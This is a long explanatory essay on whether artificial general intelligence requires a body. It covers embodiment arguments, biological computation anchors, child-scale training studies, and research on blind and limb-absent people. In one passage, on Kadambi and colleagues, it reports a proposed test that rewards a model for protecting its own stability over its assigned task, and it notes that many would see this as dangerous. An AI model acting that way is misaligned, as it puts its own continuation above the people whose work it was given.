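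Training on text reduces a similar measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next piece of text, but only by adjusting the model. Nothing the model does can change which word comes next in an existing book.

The argument works against a model trained only in that way. It is much weaker against a model that writes a program, runs it and deals with the crash, because that model's actions affect what it observes next. Ma and Narayanan agree with Pezzulo and colleagues that understanding causes requires interaction, and deny only that the interaction must be physical. Feedback from a compiler does correct the model, but it covers less of the world than physical feedback such as falling. A model whose weights stay fixed after training also keeps less of what it learns than an animal does.

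Can practice on a computer prepare a system for the physical world? The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel thinks not, in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025):

1. A truly general intelligence must be able to solve problems that arise in the physical world, such as repairing a car or untying a knot.
2. Nobody can fully convert such problems into symbols. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way.
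3. Language models have probably learned rules about symbols, not how the world works.
4. So they won't become generally intelligent, and neither will a system made by joining separate models of text, images and action.

Most definitions of AGI reject the first premise, that physical skill belongs in the test. The second confuses doing a job with understanding it. Pen and paper can't sweep a floor, but the computer inside a cleaning robot also only receives and sends numbers, and motors move the robot. Spiegel could reply that the robot's numbers come from the floor itself rather than from what people have said about it. That is a better argument, but it is about where the data comes from, not about symbols as such.

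Spiegel's example for the third premise is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". Anyone who has seen both objects knows what is wrong with it. A system that has never seen either could still reject the sentence by treating "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories, with a special rule that only apples go in fridges. With enough text, it could learn a rule for every such case and appear to understand sizes when it doesn't.

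The number of possible pairs makes this less likely. With 10,000 nouns there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and most of them never appear in any text. A system that stored a rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers, and could also judge pairs that weren't in its training text. Spiegel expects training to find whatever is easiest to learn, and here that is a small piece of knowledge about the world. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this knowledge models actually acquire.

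Spiegel's doubts about joining separate models are harder to answer. Engineers typically train one component for text and another for images, then connect them, so the two may represent the same concept differently. He also objects that models copy people's concepts without ever learning how people formed them. He would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. But this is an argument for a better design, and a simulated world might be enough to train it.

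Tan and Jaiswal make a related argument that nobody can plan a feasible route without knowing what makes a route feasible, including whether the ceiling is high enough and whether the floor will hold. They conclude that AGI requires a body, although they admit that many of its component abilities do not. They suggest that the whole needs one because abilities depend on one another in ways that appear only in the uncontrolled world. This may be true, but the plan in their example needs information about ceilings and floors, which a building's drawings can supply.

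### Having something to lose

Pezzulo and colleagues also describe an organism's interactions as life-sustaining, and a compiler can't provide interactions of that kind. *Enactive* theorists, who treat cognition as part of how a living thing keeps itself going, think meaning comes from these interactions. Sugar counts as food only for an organism that needs it. Nothing is good or bad for a program in the same way, so on this view its symbols matter only to its users.

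Enactive theorists and supporters of active inference don't fully agree. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the two approaches need each other because the free-energy theory lacks an account of meaning and the enactive account lacks a formal model of agency. Critics of this alliance doubt that minimising free energy is enough to make something an agent, because the agent, rather than the environment, must regulate the exchange between them. If people who believe meaning comes from life can't agree on which systems qualify, it is hard to use their criterion to rule out a machine.

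Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, offer a more practical version, which the journal *Neuron* published in April 2026. They distinguish *external embodiment*, or interaction with the surrounding world, from *internal embodiment*, a continuing model of one's own internal state. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Their argument is roughly:

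1. Human understanding, memory and empathy draw on signals from inside the body.
2. Language models have no internal states that they must monitor and keep stable.
3. Without an equivalent, models will fall short of people at generalising and at behaving well towards others.

Their everyday example is a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" A person takes this as a request, knows where their own hands are and plans how to pass the salt. Their experimental example is the point-light display, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People immediately recognise the dots as a person, but Gemini 2.0 described one such picture as a constellation. Later models recognised an upright figure, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it was turned by 20 degrees.

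The failures with the dots are weak evidence that AI needs a body. Kadambi and colleagues attribute the human skill to expertise in moving one's own body, but they also report it in newborns, who have never walked. Evolution may have provided it. Kadambi and colleagues also expect more training and better architectures to fix such failures, which would be odd if the cause were the lack of a body.

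Better evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the paper. *What General Intelligence Requires* describes his studies of patients who could still reason logically but had lost the bodily signals that normally influence decisions. They made systematically bad choices, which is good evidence that human brains use feelings to decide. A machine might rank its options by other means, as chess programs do, but nobody has shown that those means work as well for the messy choices the patients got wrong.

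Kadambi and colleagues' proposal also weakens the case for a body. They propose giving models simulated variables such as energy and temperature, and testing whether the models rest or look for "food" when these run low. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that they don't think AI has to replicate human neurobiology. A simulated energy level is a substitute for a metabolism, so their proposal is a shortcut. Enactive theorists would presumably reject it because the model doesn't die when its energy reaches zero.

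Kadambi and colleagues expect internal states to make AI safer, because the demands of survival restrain behaviour. But self-regulation alone doesn't make an agent safe for others, since sharks regulate their internal states and still attack other animals. In the simulations they cite, agents helped each other only when the experimenters coupled the agents' internal states, so that one agent's distress affected the other. One of the tests Kadambi and colleagues propose rewards a model for protecting its own stability when this conflicts with its assigned task, which many people would consider dangerous.

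### The layers one by one

Bodily abilities differ so much that a single verdict on "skipping the body" is not very useful. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, only one of which is embodiment, and argues that meeting one does not meet another, which is a reason to judge these abilities separately. A system with perfectly grounded symbols might still be unable to predict what an action would cause, and one with an ideal body might still be unable to learn from a culture.

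Bakshi doesn't rule out general intelligence without a body, but he holds that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Even this weaker claim seems too strong, since the evidence for it comes only from people.

For each layer, builders can omit the ability, inherit it from human records or add it later. The table shows the usual proposal for each layer and the claim about bodies that would rule it out. It leaves out the claim that a body is the easiest route, because that claim implies only that skipping a layer will be harder.

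| Layer | Usual proposal | Claim that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily regulation | Omit | A body is part of what intelligence is |
| Perception | Inherit from pictures and recordings, add live sensors later | Intelligence cannot develop without a body |
| Motor control | Omit, or add later | Physical skill belongs in the test (if omitted); intelligence cannot develop without a body (if late) |
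| Spatial and physical understanding | Inherit, then practise in simulation | Intelligence cannot develop without a body |
| Understanding other minds | Inherit | A body is part of what intelligence is |
| Language | Inherit, and start here | Intelligence cannot develop without a body |
| Abstract reasoning | Inherit, then practise | A body is part of what intelligence is |

*Bodily regulation* is the only layer that most builders leave out entirely. The enactive view rules this out. Under the developmental claim, whether builders can skip this layer would depend on whether a simulated version, like the one Kadambi and colleagues propose, could serve the same function during learning.

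*Perception* is only partly skipped, since a photograph records what somebody else looked at. Harnad's solution would rule out learning words before perception, because it requires sensory categories first. Chalmers would allow that order, but would expect a system without sensory experience to have an incomplete concept of red. This may not affect its performance, since he suggests that an ideal reasoner who knew every physical fact about colour but had never seen any might answer every question that a sighted person could.

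People disagree about when a system should learn *motor control*, as well as whether it needs to. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, get most of their concepts from text and images on the web and learn to move afterwards. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion", because children learn to move first. The inversion matters only if early movement shapes concepts in a way that later movement can't. Chalmers doubts that the gap between a text model's representations and bodily action is large, citing work in which researchers adapted such representations to bodily action with brief training.

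The case for a body as the easiest route is strongest for *spatial and physical understanding*. Ma and Narayanan would leave this layer out, arguing that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without physical intuition. But AGI as most people define it needs this layer, because people use spatial reasoning in many cognitive tasks, including the suitcase and kitchen questions in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A bodiless AGI would therefore have to learn it from records or simulation. Both are possible in principle, but Ma and Narayanan themselves say that learning physical intuition that way would be extremely inefficient.

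*Understanding other minds* comes before speech in Bennett's list, and Kadambi and colleagues suggest that people do it partly by mapping others' actions onto their own motor systems. Language models learn it from novels, arguments and letters in which people explain themselves. Bakshi reviews studies in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most standard tests of this ability, and others in which models did much worse once researchers reworded the questions. Those models are now old, and neither result shows that they needed a body to do better. If empathy means feeling what another person feels, a system without feelings lacks it by definition, but tests can measure only the separate ability to predict what that person will do.

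Builders start with language. Harnad, and Bender and Koller, would reject that starting point if the system had nothing but text. Their objection weakens each time engineers connect the system to images, tools or people who correct its answers.

The case for skipping the bodily layers is strongest for *abstract reasoning*. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build even abstract ideas from bodily ones, such as understanding from grasping and "more" from a rising pile. This may explain why people say they have "grasped" a proof, but it doesn't show that proving a theorem requires a body, and AI systems now prove theorems without one. Anyone who still holds that a body is an essential part of reasoning has to deny that these systems reason, and then explain what other process produces a correct proof that no human had found.

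## How much experience and computation did biology use, and what could replace it?

A shortcut past the bodily stages still has to supply whatever those stages produced. Researchers have estimated the amount in bytes of information, arithmetic operations, and words or hours of experience. Some of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of a trillion or more, but they help show which of biology's inputs a builder could replace.

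### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses this figure as one of several biological reference points for estimating how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with an economic impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

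The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells whose strengths change as a person learns. At one byte each, they would hold 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times the capacity of the genome. Nobody knows how much a synapse stores, but even at one bit each, the total would be about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

The genome therefore cannot list the strengths of the connections. Erdil's account of evolution relies on this limit, called the genome bottleneck. The genome can still encode inborn skills, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth, because short instructions can produce a lot. A few lines of code, for example, can print a million digits of pi. But the genome has no room for a long list of arbitrary facts, such as the vocabulary of French or the way home from school, so each brain has to learn them.

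Estimates of the genome's size differ because they measure different things. Erdil gives 400 megabytes for the same 3 billion base pairs, or about one bit per pair, but doesn't show the calculation. The sequence contains many repeats, so compression might explain part of the difference. He also mentions 4 megabytes, which counts only the parts of one person's genome that other people don't share. That is too low for this purpose, because the shared parts are also needed to build a brain. The 750-megabyte figure is an upper limit, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and mice have about as many base pairs as humans. The argument works with any of these figures.

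A builder of AI therefore has to replace both evolution's design of the learner and the training each lifetime provides. The bottleneck gives some support to people who think a body is necessary, because genes leave so much for experience to fill in, and an animal's experience comes through its body. But much of what a person learns is experience passed down from other people.

### The computation in one lifetime

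The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one such step:

10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

Cotra uses the middle value, 10^24, though the inputs are uncertain. She cites a lower firing rate, 0.1 to 2 times a second, but allows for up to ten times as many synapses.

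Training runs reached the range for a human lifetime years ago. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) puts the largest runs past 10^24 FLOP around 2023. The computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached roughly 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, ten times the top of the lifetime range.

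Matching a lifetime's computation was evidently not enough. GPT-4 was trained with more computation than GPT-3 and still scored 27 out of 100 on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Erdil infers that the brain's learning algorithms are better than current ones in many domains. In 2020, Cotra had already assumed that engineers would need about 1,000 times a lifetime's computation. One of her reasons was that building an artificial version of a natural object tends to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing the natural one. Another was that babies may be born with a head start on faces, objects and language. Her median estimate was 10^27 FLOP, which she raised to 10^28 because AI companies could already have afforded much cheaper runs and would probably have paid for them if they had worked.

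A model also has to be trained only once, while every child starts from the beginning. Millions of copies can share that training run, so it may be quite efficient even if it uses a hundred lifetimes of computation.

### The computation in all of evolution

For evolution as a whole, Cotra counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. She takes the typical animal to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm:

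10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^25 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

This is her "evolution anchor". One reason to use nematodes is that, by the same reckoning, together they perform slightly more operations per second than all the humans alive today.

The estimate may be far too low because it leaves out single-celled life before neurons and the computation needed to simulate an environment. Evolution tested animals in the physical world, but a programmer repeating the process would have to simulate that world too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that simulating it in full microscopic detail would be utterly infeasible, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence requires so much realism.

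The estimate may also be far too high, because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that nobody knows which.

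Their own estimate, which counts mainly insect neurons, is that rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Most of that range comes from how much detail the simulation includes about each neuron.

Computation uses energy, so the limited energy available to living things sets an upper limit on how much computation biology could have used. Estimates of this limit also disagree. Erdil uses 10^45 FLOP, while *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* refines the thermodynamic estimate to 1.79 × 10^40, a more precise figure than the subject allows.

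At 10^41 FLOP, repeating evolution would take a million billion times the computation of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation can prove theorems, whereas we would expect almost no progress towards general intelligence if it could come only from a search on that scale. They can do this partly because they learn from experience that people recorded, and evolution had already used the computation needed to produce those people.

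### Why our existence says little about the difficulty

Moravec and others have argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

Shulman and Bostrom identify a gap in this argument. Intelligence might evolve easily and appear on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 produces it. In both cases, everyone who can ask which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this *observer selection effect*, the fact that we evolved doesn't tell us how likely intelligence is to evolve, just as interviewing only lottery winners wouldn't tell us the odds of winning.

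It also affects the evolution anchor, which counts the computation on one planet where the search worked. If most such searches fail, the expected computation per success is higher, in proportion to the number of planets needed to get one.

How much the effect matters depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if they were randomly drawn from some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Both scenarios then predict our situation equally well, so our existence favours neither. The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing at all is evidence for theories that imply more observers. This overwhelmingly favours easy intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling an empirical question with almost no evidence.

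Convergent evolution offers a partial remedy for the observer selection effect, even under self-sampling. The effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the observers' own ancestry, so traits that evolved again in other lineages are evidence about how hard they are to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Evolving abilities like these from the first simple nervous systems is therefore unlikely to require astronomical luck.

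The remedy is only partial because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons could have been the lucky step. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that couldn't scale up to human intelligence. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, although the first to get there may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats.

The timing of evolution adds a little more evidence. If intelligence needed many very improbable steps, then on the planets where it evolved, it would tend to appear just before they became uninhabitable. When it appeared on Earth, the planet probably had up to a billion habitable years left. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Robin Hanson that if seven such steps were needed, only 21% of the planets that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. They conclude that there were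 probably fewer than eight such steps, with at most one in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

This evidence is more reassuring about animal abilities than about the step from animals to people, which Zador and colleagues assume is small. But engineers still find it hard to build dexterity, which evolved many times, while models have learned language, which evolved once, from written records. How often an ability evolved seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to copy from people who already have it.

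### Bytes and words

Learning also takes data, and here the comparison between children and machines depends on the unit. In 2024, Yann LeCun argued that a four-year-old has already taken in far more data than a language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

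A large language model at the time learned from about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) of roughly two bytes each. That is 2 × 10^13 bytes, about a fiftieth of the child's total. LeCun concluded that text alone would never be enough for human-level intelligence.

The ratio of the child's data to the text data depends heavily on the assumed data rate per nerve fibre. LeCun's rate implies about ten bytes a second for each of 2 million fibres. At one byte a second per fibre, the child's total falls to 10^14 bytes, about the same as 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each.

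A more serious objection is that the number of raw bytes doesn't measure useful information. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes, more than the whole text of English Wikipedia. Defenders of the argument can reply that repetition helps, because a learner can predict each moment from the last and learn how things move from its mistakes. That is a good reason to train on video, but the byte count still doesn't measure how much there is to learn. A child born blind receives almost none of those bytes and still learns to talk and reason.

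Counted in words, though, language models get far more experience than children do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child has heard by age five at about 50 million, while language models typically train on trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets 200,000 times as many as the child. Cotra estimates that a person reading without sleep would need about 100 lifetimes to finish even GPT-3's smaller training text.

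### Models trained on a child's share

Training a model on roughly the input a child gets is a better test than counting. The BabyLM Challenge has done this for text since 2023. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The 2026 edition adds Dutch and Chinese to English (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

Many entries are scored on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual adults. Ten times the data raised the best score by only five points, so models do much of their learning in the first 10 million words.

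That result looks close to human performance, but others are worse. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on rarer constructions, the kind that linguists cite as evidence for inborn grammar. It did barely better than chance on how to turn statements into questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

The models also don't learn quite as children do. Only about a tenth of the best model's words came from speech directed at children, and a third of its text came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a much larger language model. The rules now allow ten passes through the data, whereas a child hears each sentence once. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules also set no limit on computation. Entrants can therefore partly make up for scarce data with extra processing, but their models still fall short of a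 five-year-old's grammar.

Training language models on text closer to what children hear makes surprisingly little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may use something in their surroundings that the models can't, such as who is talking to them.

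Other researchers have added the child's view of the world, using cameras on infants' heads. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of such video, about three months of waking life. The model receives one full frame and 10% of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest. To do that well, it must infer what is moving and how. The researchers then test the model by altering its input. For example, if they shift a small patch of a cup, the model should predict that only the rest of the cup moves with it.

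Without any labelled examples, the model learned to track motion and pick out objects almost as well as systems trained with human labels. It correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time, and was nearly perfect at predicting what happens in the next instant when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well.

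This is the best evidence here that a machine can learn from as little experience as a child does. It also answers part of an objection in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) that earlier models saw shuffled video many times. Aw and colleagues trained one version on a single pass through the video in order of the child's age, shuffling only within short periods such as a day, and it performed similarly.

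The model never moved anything itself, which counts against the claim that physical understanding requires acting. But the children moved and chose where to look, so the model inherited their experience very directly through the video. The researchers also designed the questions that draw out the model's knowledge, and they compare these questions to circuits that evolution might have built in. The model has no words, and the tests didn't cover object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

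Words are much harder to learn. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of infant video with the accompanying speech, then tested them on matching words and sentences to pictures. They scored 54% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The same designs scored 67% and 62% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

People talking near a baby seldom describe what the baby is looking at, whereas a caption describes its photograph. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, the match between words and pictures was 0.01 for the infant video and 0.92 for the captions. When the researchers mismatched three-quarters of the captions, the better design still scored 61%, so it could learn from a minority of good examples. The infant recordings apparently contain too few good examples, at least for these models.

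Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child, and it learned to match some words to objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended that work to three children. Lin and colleagues' test also covers rare words and grammar, which may partly explain its lower scores. Models trained on video from a few children can also generalize poorly. One in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), trained on video from three babies, performed very poorly on video filmed by adults.

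Children still learn words from this unpromising material. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to follow gaze and pointing, connect speech with things seen a moment ago, and link words to actions and their effects. Some of these would be easier with a body, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that having one would help models learn from less data. But nobody has yet shown that adding a body closes the gap, and a better way of matching speech to video might also close it.

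### Which costs can be paid another way

Evolution's search for a good learner was the largest part of what biology used, and engineers already have a substitute for it: they design learning systems deliberately and keep improving them. Astral Codex Ten reports that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of roughly 30% a year. Inherited experience can replace much of what a child learns firsthand. Companies can also buy more computation than a person uses in a lifetime, and Erdil expects the first human-level systems to make up for worse algorithms this way.

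Data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from little data, is the remaining problem. A model can do without it where records are plentiful or where it can practise quickly, as in mathematics and programming. More computation helps less when the information was never recorded and attempts can't be sped up. Aw and colleagues' results suggest that better design can reduce the need for data, at least in vision.

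A model that needs trillions of words to learn is at little disadvantage in chemistry, because people have written so much about it. In a repair shop where nobody has written anything down, it would have to learn the job from a few weeks of watching and trying, as an apprentice does.

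## What can be learned about the physical world without seeing it or moving in it?

Psychologists have studied people and animals that could see but not move around on their own, and people who could move but had never seen. Language models lack experience of both seeing and moving. If lacking either one always left a large gap in a person's understanding, it would be hard to believe that a model could fill both gaps from records.

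### Watching without moving

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, most of which they had kept in the dark for their first two or three months. For three hours a day, they attached each pair to opposite ends of a pivoting bar inside a striped drum. One kitten walked while the other sat in a gondola, where it saw much the same stripes but had no control over the movement.

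After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens reached out with their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did none of these things, but they behaved normally after two days of running free in a lit room.

Held and Hein's kitten experiment, a classic argument that watching is not enough, showed that an animal has to move to learn to guide its movements by sight. It did not show that an animal has to move to understand space, because every test required a movement guided by sight. A carried kitten might have seen the drop but not known how to respond to it. Aw and colleagues' video model could judge which of two points was further away, even though it had never moved anything.

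Studies of human babies give some support to the broader claim. In the "A-not-B" test, a baby finds a toy several times in one hiding place, then watches someone hide it in another. Young babies keep searching the old place. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a study of babies who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled baby-walker searched in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet get around. Babies who crawl early might be ahead in other ways too, but that explains less about the babies who used a walker.

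James Rivière, Roger Lécuyer and their colleagues tested children who had never got around by themselves at all. The children had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles so much that they never crawl or walk. None of them had driven a powered wheelchair. They were between 20 and 37 months old, and the researchers compared them with healthy children of the same age. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, summarise three experiments:

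- Twelve children with the disease looked for an object under one of several cups, after an experimenter had turned the tray around by 180 degrees. They did as well as the healthy children.
- Fourteen had to work out which of three places an object was in after it had moved out of sight. They did significantly better than the healthy children.
- Twelve French-speaking children understood words for spatial relations as well as the healthy children did, and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind".

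These children could not move around on their own, but they could see, sit up and reach for a cup, and adults carried them and fetched things for them. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that the children watched more attentively than others, or that they learned through language because they had to persuade other people to act for them. If they learned through language, they were still acting on the world and seeing the results, by asking other people to do things.

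Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving oneself around is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing spatial skills. Among healthy Dutch children, the age of first crawling or walking did not predict spatial memory at four and six, though how much they explored did. The samples of children whose disease kept them from moving around were small, and even the youngest were nearly a year older than the babies in the A-not-B study, so they could have started late and caught up. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that brains affected by such a disease may develop differently from others. Crawling may simply be the most common of several ways children can learn about space.

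### Recognising movements one cannot make

According to *motor simulation* theories, people understand what someone else is doing by imitating the movement in their own brains. Someone born without arms has no arm movements to imitate, so they should find it harder to recognise what other people's arms are doing.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza have tested for years whether people can recognize actions that they cannot perform themselves. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), they studied five people born without upper limbs and concluded that vision alone was enough to perceive and interpret actions, even in very poor images. They partly changed their minds after adding three more people, concluding in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) that simulating a movement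 with the same body part can help people recognize it when conditions are poor.

Eight people born without arms and 27 people with arms watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip started at a third of a second and grew longer in 14 steps. The people born without arms typically needed 4.3 steps to name the action, and those with arms needed 4.7. So the people born without arms recognised ordinary actions at least as efficiently as those with arms.

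The result was different when the researchers showed the actor only as 12 moving dots, the kind of display that some AI models failed to interpret in the tests by Kadambi and colleagues. People with arms typically recognised 14 of 20 arm actions and 17 of 20 other actions. The seven participants who had legs but no arms recognised 10 arm actions and 18 others. The eighth, who had no legs either, did worse on both than the people with arms. All eight had little trouble recognising the same arm actions in ordinary video, so they were familiar with the actions.

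Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that vision is enough for recognising familiar actions seen clearly, and that silent imitation helps when the image is poor. This partly supports Kadambi and colleagues, who attributed people's skill at recognising actions from dots to expertise in moving their own bodies. The support is only partial because people without that expertise still recognised about half of the arm actions.

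The eight people described as "born without upper limbs" also had a range of bodies. Only three had no part of either arm, and one had working hands attached close to the shoulders. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* criticises earlier studies of this kind for drawing conclusions from between one and five people. It reports that people born with one hand are worse at telling whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the posture is complex or the angle is unusual. Watching other people's hands may teach someone roughly how hands bend, but not everything hands can do.

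*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly found that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently. The paper calls this proof that vision alone can be enough, but allows that these people's visual systems may have become unusually good to compensate.

### What blind people know about appearance

John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone blind from birth might learn to call marigolds yellow and believe that "yellow" named their texture.

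Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that blind children do much better than this. They followed three of them from the age of about 18 months to five years. The children's speech was mildly delayed at first but then developed normally, and they used words like "look" and "see" as early as sighted children did. *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) describes how they tested what one three-year-old meant by these words.

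When a blind girl was told to touch a table, she tapped or banged it. When she was told to look at it, she ran her hands all over it. When she was told to "touch the table but don't look at it", she banged it, then explored its surface once she was allowed to look. Sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their covered eyes towards the table when told to look. For all of them, "look" meant exploring with their main sense.

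She also knew that her mother's way of looking was different from hers. When asked to let her mother see something, she held it up at a distance instead of handing it over. When asked to make sure her mother couldn't see it, she put her body between her mother and the object.

Landau and Gleitman searched 15 hours of video for an explanation of how the child had learned the meaning of "look". The mother used nearly all her common verbs when something was within the child's reach, so this alone could not distinguish "look" from "put" or "play". Grammar could, because people say "let's see if Granny's home" but not "let's put if Granny's home". Landau and Gleitman showed that sentence patterns, together with whether an object was nearby, were enough to tell all the mother's common verbs apart.

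Their analysis bears on language models because a model gets sentence patterns from text. These patterns can show that "see" appears in the same kinds of sentences as other verbs of perception. However, this child learned from the patterns in combination with objects she held, and a text model can't handle objects.

According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), blind children know fewer words for things that people see but rarely touch, such as flags and the moon.

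Blind adults have gaps too. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked twenty people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort and rank animals by appearance. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The correlation between the blind group's piles and the sighted group's was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

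Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If a bat is a mammal, it probably has fur, and if it flies, it is probably shaped like a bird, but neither fact helps with colour. If blind people had mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was easiest for sighted people to describe and which they named far more consistently than shape.

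On average, blind and sighted people ranked animals by size in nearly the same order, but individual blind people agreed with a reference ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups in this study knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

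Knowing what colour something is also turned out to be different from understanding colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), people said what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and whether two of the same object were likely to match. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the sample as 20 blind and 19 sighted people. The two groups sometimes disagreed about an object's colour but answered the other questions very similarly. Indiana Public Media reports in *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) that one blind person wrongly thought polar bears were black but gave a sensible reason, that being black would help them absorb heat. Blind people could also reason about the colours of objects the researchers had invented, so they weren't just repeating what someone had told them.

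Even some odd associations don't depend entirely on sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind since early life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. People may learn part of this association from language and the rest from seeing.

### Losing hearing, or language

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and had very little language until she was nearly seven, when a teacher began spelling words into her hand. She later earned a university degree and wrote books. Other deaf-blind people have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the lips, jaw and throat move. Touch gave them access to language, which let them learn about things far beyond their reach. However, Keller had seen and heard for a year and a half, and nobody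 can say how much that early experience contributed.

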